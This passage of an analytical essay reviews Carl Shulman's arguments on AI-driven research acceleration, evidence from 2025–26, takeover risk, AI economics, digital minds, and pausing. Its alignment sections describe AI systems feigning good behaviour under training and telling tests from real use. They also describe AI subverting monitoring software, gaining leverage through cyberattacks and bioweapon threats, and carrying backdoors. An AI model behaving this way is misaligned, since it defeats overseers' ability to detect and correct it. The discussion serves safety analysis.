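The loop can start before AGI. Shulman looks for the point at which AI contributes about as much to research as people do. AI might then raise researchers' productivity by 50% or 100% and cut the software doubling time from eight months to four. It could do this while still worse than people at much of the job, because it is cheap enough to run thousands of times on a small problem, or to write more practice problems for later models than any human staff could. Human-level AI comes late in this process. By then, a field that had employed tens of thousands of people could have tens of millions of chips doing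 the work of hundreds of millions of researchers.

Shulman had made parts of this argument before he started the blog. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) discussed AI that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and the great acceleration that might follow. Shulman told Patel that he first did the chip calculation about ten years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly with data from Intel and other large chip makers. In the interview, as on the blog, he starts from public data.

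### Brains and the case for scale

Shulman used the same method to estimate when AGI might arrive. In the 2000s he spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude of computing that AGI might need, from a tiny fraction of what an insect's brain uses to the amount needed for a brute-force search like evolution's. By 2023 he thought the current growth in spending would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude within ten years or so, so he put about half of his probability in that period. If training runs costing $100 billion didn't produce AGI, he expected progress to slow to the pace of general economic growth. This reasoning depends on the even spread he started with, and someone who thinks AGI needs an insight that more computing won't supply would reject it.

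He also looked to primates for evidence that scale matters. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the neurons in many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to train it. Shulman compared this to training a bigger AI model for longer. If humans got their abilities largely from larger brains and longer training, AI might gain abilities in the same way.

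Shulman thinks other animals did not evolve large brains because the drawbacks usually outweighed the benefits. An animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving a 30-month childhood. Large brains were worthwhile for humans because humans were large and long-lived, and because language and technology gave them more to learn from each other. Even then, the benefits only narrowly outweighed the drawbacks, since the brain uses about 20% of our energy and, by Shulman's figures, doubling its size would add only about two standard deviations of cognitive ability. AI developers don't face this problem, because doubling a training run roughly doubles its cost.

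Another worry is that human intelligence may have been a fluke. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so our existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. Shulman had examined this problem in his 2012 paper with Nick Bostrom on the difficulty of building AI. He told Patel he doesn't think the problem matters much, because octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately and AI developers can skip early steps such as the first cells. Shulman had also counted neurons on his blog, but to ask how much animals matter morally.

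The primate evidence is stronger support for the claim that scale helps than for the claim that scale is enough. Human brains and culture grew together, so a comparison with chimpanzees can't separate their effects. Recent AI progress hasn't come only from bigger training runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's models changed little in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length.

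### Diminishing returns and experiments

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, partly because researchers find the easy ideas first. A self-improving system would have to work harder for each gain, and he thinks people who predict an explosion haven't shown that its abilities would grow faster than the difficulty. Shulman's chip data are a direct answer to this, since they show how much more labour each doubling took. Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller improvements in what computers can do. If so, doubling effective compute might not double useful research. Shulman can reply that the doubling would at least allow twice as many copies of the same AI to run, which he calls a lower bound, though twice as many copies may not make twice as many discoveries.

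The copies also need chips on which to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so doubling labour alone speeds up research only 1.41 times. If the number of chips stays fixed and each doubling takes 30% more effort than the last, the doublings in Shulman's loop take 8, 7.4 and 6.8 months instead of 8, 5.2 and 3.4. Progress would slow down if each doubling took over 41% more effort, which is not far above the top of Shulman's range. More efficient software might restore some of the speed by reducing the computing that experiments need, but a modest error in his guess could still decide whether there is an explosion.

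Shulman accepted that there was "a lot of truth" in the idea of bottlenecks. He said that the stronger the bottlenecks are, the more of the gains from AI will arrive only when it can do the whole job. He expected experiments on the largest models to be expensive, and thought AI would learn what it could from small networks and from programming and mathematics problems. He also expected software improvements to approach a limit on any given stock of chips, but only after AI had far surpassed people.

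### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), most of the staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With less confidence, they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Shulman had described a speedup of about this size as the early part of the loop.

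Reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding successful answers, may instead explain Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about as much. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same one-off gain arriving later at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that three of four measures of ability showed faster improvement from around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's report may contain an answer, but as Cotra notes, the published version omits its reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

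If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reckons that software progress had to be two to three times as fast. Under her assumption about experiments, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times once she allows for ideas getting harder to find. This figure can't confirm her assumption because it depends on it, but Anthropic's staff informally estimated a similar gain of about 12 times. METR's *Notes* reports that in July Thomas Kwa had inferred a gain of more than two times from the amount of code the staff were merging.

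Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of the loop from Shulman's earlier work, weighs the evidence in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He became much more confident that better AI quickly supplies more research labour. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

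Later in November, METR published a more dramatic result, based on OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) had released the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

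This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly got better, but it doesn't show why. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it had not yet put into larger runs. That would produce the same bend in the curve without any feedback. A feedback loop like the one Shulman describes should keep shortening the time between improvements, even with the same chips and human staff. Two straight lines show one change of pace, but not whether the pace is still rising. To test for feedback, we would need to know how much computing power went into each model and how much of the research AI did.

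The measure also has limits. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards models for success at tasks. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two such indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs.

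The study of Anthropic is therefore better evidence for Shulman's argument than the sevenfold figure. It is direct evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. Whether the gains will keep compounding is still unknown.

### Little time to fix alignment

Most of the takeover scenarios that worry Shulman begin with AI doing AI research. Developers train a model by adjusting it towards behaviour that earns a high score. A model may behave well because it is honest, or because it has other goals and expects its trainers to change it if it misbehaves. Both kinds of model earn the same score. Training can even favour the second kind, since people sometimes give low scores to true answers they don't want to hear. Shulman compares the developers to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom.

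Shulman thinks people could lose control early and without noticing if AI systems subverted the software that monitors them. The systems could then gain leverage over governments through cyberattacks and the threat of biological weapons, and could offer technology to states that cooperated. The argument about biological weapons draws on his blog, and he again used the Soviet weapons programme as his example.

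Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Some dangerous motives might appear only in models close to human ability, and by then research could be moving so fast that developers would have only months to find and correct them. Shulman had already considered this problem in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which discussed a transition so fast that people would lack time to deliberate or to supervise it.

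### Why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Shulman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI kills us at 95% or more, but Shulman himself thought it probably would not. One reason was that he set a lower standard for success than perfect values. He thought it would be enough for the first systems to be about as trustworthy as a very ethical human, because they could then help make their successors safer. Shulman said that even Yudkowsky thinks we would have a good chance with software copies of human brains.

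Shulman also finds some hope in human motives. Evolution and learning reward us for things like food and pleasure, yet many people would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure, because they care about their children or about real events. So reward doesn't always produce a mind that cares only about reward, and an AI trained to be honest might stay honest even when it could seize control of its own rewards. The human example shows that this is possible, but not that developers know how to achieve it.

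Shulman also thinks AI conspirators would face an obstacle that human rebels don't, because people who check 1,000 random samples of an AI's work can use what they find to change every future copy. By contrast, police who catch one crime in a million deter almost nobody. Developers could also train models to deceive in cases where the truth is known, and use the results to build a lie detector that reads a model's internal workings. Even if the first systems were hostile, humans might get useful alignment research from them while still controlling the computers.

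Much of this depends on whether a model can tell when someone is watching. Shulman hoped that limited systems would often guess wrong. The evidence since then is mixed. In August 2025 Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa found that leading models struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. But in a study METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit and two colleagues examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test can behave well only when doing so affects its score. Checking random samples of real work avoids part of this problem, as long as people can recognise bad work.

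### From one in ten to one in four or five

Shulman said that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%. He had hoped for 40 or 50 years in which people could build movements and prepare. Only about 15 years later, AI was advancing very rapidly, and he now put the chance at one in four or one in five, "depending on the day". He meant AI systems seizing power by force or trickery, not a society choosing to give them rights. He thought there was a big chance that such a takeover would kill everyone.

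These figures are Shulman's judgements rather than results from a model. They are at least twice Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, which Shulman and Thornley still used in their 2024 paper. The estimates are not quite comparable, because Ord's covers a century and Shulman gave no period.

One of his own papers complicates the reason he gave for the increase. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. As Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), they argued that an early transition would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software takes a long time to arrive, hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, and a breakthrough can then run immediately on a huge stock of chips. An early arrival therefore leaves fewer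 years to prepare but should make the transition less abrupt. By 2023 Shulman expected companies to have enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, so an early arrival had lost much of this advantage.

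## The 2024 interviews: economy, digital minds and government after AGI

In 2023 Shulman explained how AI might come to do its own research. In two long interviews with Rob Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours released in June and July 2024, he described the world that might follow, starting with its economy. He thought it more likely than not that a transition of roughly this kind would clearly begin within 20 years.

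### From cheap thinking to fast growth

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity costs less than a cent an hour, while millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour. If computers were as efficient as brains, a cent of electricity could power an hour of work like a doctor's or an engineer's. Even hardware that needed a hundred times as much power would use less than a dollar of electricity an hour. The chip would cost more than the power. Shulman's example is Nvidia's H100, which sold for about $30,000 and which he thinks roughly matches a brain in calculations per second, though not in memory. Spread over three years of constant use, $30,000 comes to $1.14 an hour.

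An AI that did $100-an-hour work on such a chip would earn the price of a second one in 300 hours, or under two weeks. Shulman admits that a rush to build chips would raise their price, because manufacturers would have to recover the cost of new factories much sooner. The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. If it had to recover the cost of all that equipment in one year, on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much, and an AI would need a month to earn the price of a chip.

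These sums are based on today's wages, which would probably fall as AI workers multiplied. In the long run, growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that until there were enough robots, people might serve as hands for AI systems that see and hear through phones. In 2024 he put the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough software, he said, one robot could replace several factory workers, and with better technology it would pay for itself in well under a year. Once robots could build more robots, and the mines and power plants that supply them, the number of human workers would no longer limit growth.

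Energy is the next constraint. The best solar cells take less than a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, or about eight months in sunny deserts. But these figures spread the energy used to build a factory over all the panels it will make, so they are too low for an industry that is building new factories as fast as it can. Shulman expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which he thinks could bring the doubling time down to about a month. He notes that solar panels cost $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 today. But the price of a panel can fall by more than the energy needed to make it, so this is weak evidence for a doubling time as short as a month.

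Shulman cited biology as proof that fast copying is physically possible. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer. Shulman agreed, but attributed much of the delay to scarce food and slow learning. Farmed chickens with unlimited food grow enormous in six weeks, and copying a trained AI also copies everything it has learned.

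Growth would stop when natural resources ran out or the Earth could not shed the waste heat. Capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would supply about a million watts per person, enough to run the equivalent of 50,000 brains. At $100 an hour around the clock, their work would be worth about $44 billion a year, which Shulman rounds up to over $50 billion. This part of the argument resembles his May 2020 blog post on how large an economy sunlight could support. The interview adds his estimate that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could come to double within months.

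### Objections and weak links

Growth has been flat or falling for 50 years, though we might expect it to be rising already if such an explosion is coming. Shulman replies that computers have done only a small share of the tasks in the economy. Each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and he expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to replace people. Chips have also been scarce compared with brains. Ten million H100s a year would add the equivalent of 10 million brains to the world's 8 billion, an increase of about 0.1%. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with his forecast but isn't evidence for it. The revenue fraction is a better test, because it should rise before total output does.

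Another objection is that extra intelligence brings declining returns. Shulman accepts this for some tasks, such as predicting the weather, which is so chaotic that an economy a trillion times larger might extend forecasts by only a week or so. But his argument only requires AI to match the best human workers and then become far more numerous. Japan produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people, even if they are no cleverer. This answers the objection well for factories but less well for research, where the earlier doubts about extra copies still apply.

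Physical bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Chip factories take years to build. Shulman says that chipmakers expand cautiously because those that overinvest can go bankrupt in a slump, and because they have to find and train skilled staff. In his view, enormous demand would remove the risk of overinvesting, and AI engineers would solve the staffing problem. He also notes that Tesla and Amazon grew by 30% to 50% a year while building real factories and warehouses. Wiblin points out that a growing company can draw on the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do. Shulman answers that Tesla came to buy so many of the world's batteries that its suppliers had to grow too. Even so, growth at that rate means doubling in roughly two years, which is much slower than he predicts.

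A process that takes a fixed amount of time would be a firmer limit, just as pregnancy and childhood limit human population growth to about 4% a year. Shulman mentioned crystals that take days to grow and experiments that take years. He had found no such process that would prevent fast growth, and he invited people to suggest some.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, makes a more general argument about bottlenecks. He calls faster growth "distinctly possible", although American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, but he expects "weak links" to delay it. Today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines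 take over the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's summary of his article, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), predicts that the effects will be modest for ten or twenty years.

Suppose a product takes 100 steps of an hour each, and machines come to do some of them instantly. If they do 50, a worker can make twice as many in the same time. If they do 99, the worker can make 100 times as many, and if they do all 100, the worker's time no longer limits output. Most of the gain comes from the last few steps. Shulman makes a similar argument about work that only people can do. If it starts as 1% of the economy and grows until it dominates, people must have become perhaps a hundred times richer.

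Shulman and Jones therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks that still need people. Shulman assumes AI that can manage companies and choose hypotheses, with robots for manual work, so no human task remains a weak link for long. He complains that many economists, asked about such AI, imagine something closer to current technology. Jones's argument covers the years before such AI arrives, which also matter. Ten or twenty years of modest growth would count against Shulman's timetable, but not against his account of an economy that already has AGI. Jones adds that the dangers may come before the large gains, since an AI that excels only at software could still help someone attack the financial system.

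### What people would owe to digital minds

In the future economy Shulman describes, AI systems vastly outnumber people. He thinks many of them will probably have desires, and lives that can go well or badly. Philosophers call such systems digital minds if their experiences or interests count morally. He had already written two papers about them with Nick Bostrom, *Sharing the world with digital minds* and *Propositions concerning digital minds and society*. In the first, they suggest asking whether a human-like mind in the AI's position, after allowing for the differences, would accept the way we treat it. At a minimum, we should not force AI systems to work against their will, or create any that wish they had never existed.

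It is hard to tell whether a system has such wishes. A chatbot that plays a sad character may be like an actor whose own feelings are different, and companies train their chatbots to deny having feelings at all. Shulman therefore wants more research on the inner workings of AI, especially by people outside the companies that sell it. He doubts that strict caution is workable, because companies constantly start and delete copies of their models, and a rule against even the smallest chance of wronging one would ban AI research as it is now done. But he would like companies to say what evidence would change their minds.

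Shulman also thinks it is wrong to force digital minds to work or to cause them deep regret, whether or not we have solved the problem of consciousness. Someone who believes that only feelings matter could disagree, because a system might feel nothing when we frustrate its goals.

Wiblin suggested training AI systems to love helping people. Shulman finds this incomplete. Developers might create unhappy minds on the way to happy ones, and some customers would want a companion that is really sad when the customer is. An AI's consent also means little if its maker designed it to consent. A company could build an AI that votes as the company wishes and hands over all its wages, so the AI's legal rights would only give the company more power. But he doesn't think it is always wrong to create a mind that enjoys serving, and gives the example of a sheepdog, which loves herding and which he considers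 it cruel to stop.

Equal treatment could also be disastrous for people. Suppose a government divides a fixed income equally among 10 billion humans, and then a trillion AI systems qualify for it too. Each human's share falls by 99%. AI systems that cost very little to run could spend their shares on making more copies, until each share was too small to feed a human. Shulman concludes that humans need some "stable favouritism", such as an endowment that no later government can tax away. This explains why humans would want special treatment, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is fair to the AI systems. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a tiny fraction of the resources in space would be enough to make everyone now alive very rich.

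Energy efficiency, the subject of Shulman's 2012 post on pleasure and pain, matters here for a different reason. Minds that need less energy could crowd out humans under a rule of equal shares. Shulman looks for terms on which humans and digital minds can both live well, and he says these ideas come from his work with Bostrom. Someone who wanted only to produce the most pleasure might welcome humans being crowded out. Shulman does not think an AI takeover would be better for digital minds in general, because the AI systems in charge could create others that suffer whenever suffering was useful.

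### AI advisers and the pandemic

In the second episode, also from 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed government. His main example was Covid-19, because he thinks officials often had reasons to ignore or hide what experts knew. Local officials in Wuhan may have wanted to avoid a panic that would hurt their careers. If a trusted AI had told them to report the outbreak, they could have defended themselves by saying they followed its advice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was delayed. An AI adviser could have told the president how this would damage his chances of re-election, and which decision to overrule. It could also have argued for spending ten times as much on vaccines and testing them sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers.

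Public access to the advice matters because a politician who ignores a forecast that voters trust will get the blame if it comes true, and one who follows it has an excuse if it turns out wrong. This could reduce politicians' neglect of rare disasters, which Shulman had discussed in 2021. He thinks that even if only 5% of voters took the forecasts seriously, those voters could decide elections.

Wiblin doubted that people would trust the advisers, and said an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that leaders could rely on systems their own allies had checked, and that most people would be appalled by deliberate sabotage if they could recognise it. The first reply matters because good advice already existed in several of his examples. Some experts knew that vaccines could arrive much faster than usual, but politicians and voters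 couldn't tell which experts were right. Even excellent advice from an AI would have made little difference if nobody trusted it.

Shulman suggests that political opponents each train a model to make accurate predictions, then examine its internal workings to find out what it treats as true. If their models agree, people have a reason to believe them, just as they can be reassured when scientists of every religion agree about the dinosaurs. Developers can test a model on events that happened after its training data ends. Training one on rare, large events is harder because there is only one history to learn from. A model that learns about the 2008 recession also learns much about unemployment that year.

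A model could also have a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes its behaviour when someone gives it a secret signal. Governments can't find every such flaw in ordinary software, and AI may be no easier to check. Trust will be hardest to establish early on, when one company or country is ahead and reluctant to share its best model. Shulman hopes that a weaker AI could then cross-examine a stronger one under rules that make lies easy to catch. If that fails, reliable advice may come too late for the decisions about AI that most need it.

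### Coups and locked-in values

The same technology could help people avoid the truth. An AI companion could spend all day protecting a believer's faith or politics from doubt, at the believer's request. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding overall, but he worries about dictatorships. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, but an AI that selected officials for sincere loyalty might have kept him out. Officials chosen this way could then demand still greater loyalty from their successors, until almost nothing could change the regime's values. Developers can refuse to serve such governments, but this won't help if anyone can download powerful models for free.

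Democracies face a related danger, because a coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and police officers, some of whom may refuse, whereas robots might all obey one person. A dictator with an automated economy would also not need citizens to work or pay taxes, and so would have less reason to treat them well. All this could happen between two elections. Shulman compares it to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 and is still in power today because the next election hasn't been held yet.

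Shulman therefore wants military and police AI to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. A large majority that includes the opposition should have to approve the AI's rules, and courts should be ready to settle disputes quickly. Governments should also check for backdoors, so that no contractor can take control of an army with a code word. He also suggests more frequent elections, though Wiblin notes that the United States would probably have to amend its constitution to hold them.

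This proposal is in tension with Shulman's worries about AI takeover. People can correct a badly designed AI only if it lets them change it, but an AI that guards against coups must sometimes refuse changes. If it misjudges which changes are illegal, it could resist its rightful owners. Shulman wants developers to solve alignment first, and the proposal would be dangerous if they had not.

### When to pause

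In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Shulman did not support it, though he supported a later statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought a pause would do the most good when AI was close to automating AI research. Developers might then have only two months for safety work that needed two years, and clear evidence of the danger would make governments more willing to act. A voluntary pause in 2023 would have used up some of that willingness early. It would also have helped the companies and countries that cared least about the danger, since they would have kept going.

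He thought the best outcome would be an international agreement that slowed AI research during its fastest stage. The next best would be a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader was far enough ahead to give up six months or a year. The worst would be a close race between companies. He said he might feel differently about a pause if it bound all the great powers. He also favoured rules that made companies report on their new models, because these would help governments intervene later.

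Anthropic has since tried a limited voluntary delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down. He announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei considers this delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

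The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects Anthropic's delay of its training run to make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Other research continues while the training run is on hold. The estimate supports Shulman's view that a company can achieve little by pausing alone, even if it risks much of its lead. But Anthropic waited mainly to make its next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure.

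Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, closer to what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Still, by these estimates, a rule that slows AI's contribution to research would delay superintelligence far more than holding up a single training run, which fits Shulman's claim about when a pause is most useful.

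His argument against a pause in 2023 may not apply to one now. AI already speeds up AI research, and in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it down. Lifland would go further and pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. An early pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious. If China kept racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

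Shulman and Lifland both want an international agreement, but they disagree about whether pausing first would help to get one, and neither can cite a close precedent for his view. Shulman expects a country that pauses alone to lose influence over those that continue, while Lifland hopes its example would persuade them to negotiate.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down because they can't see the edge. Shulman's plan faces the same problem, because a government that means to pause later has to recognise the right moment. By Shulman's own account, the most dangerous stage could last only months, while the treaties and chip tracking needed to enforce a pause take years to set up. He wants governments to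 start preparing early, without pausing. Otherwise, they may be unable to enforce a pause when they want one.
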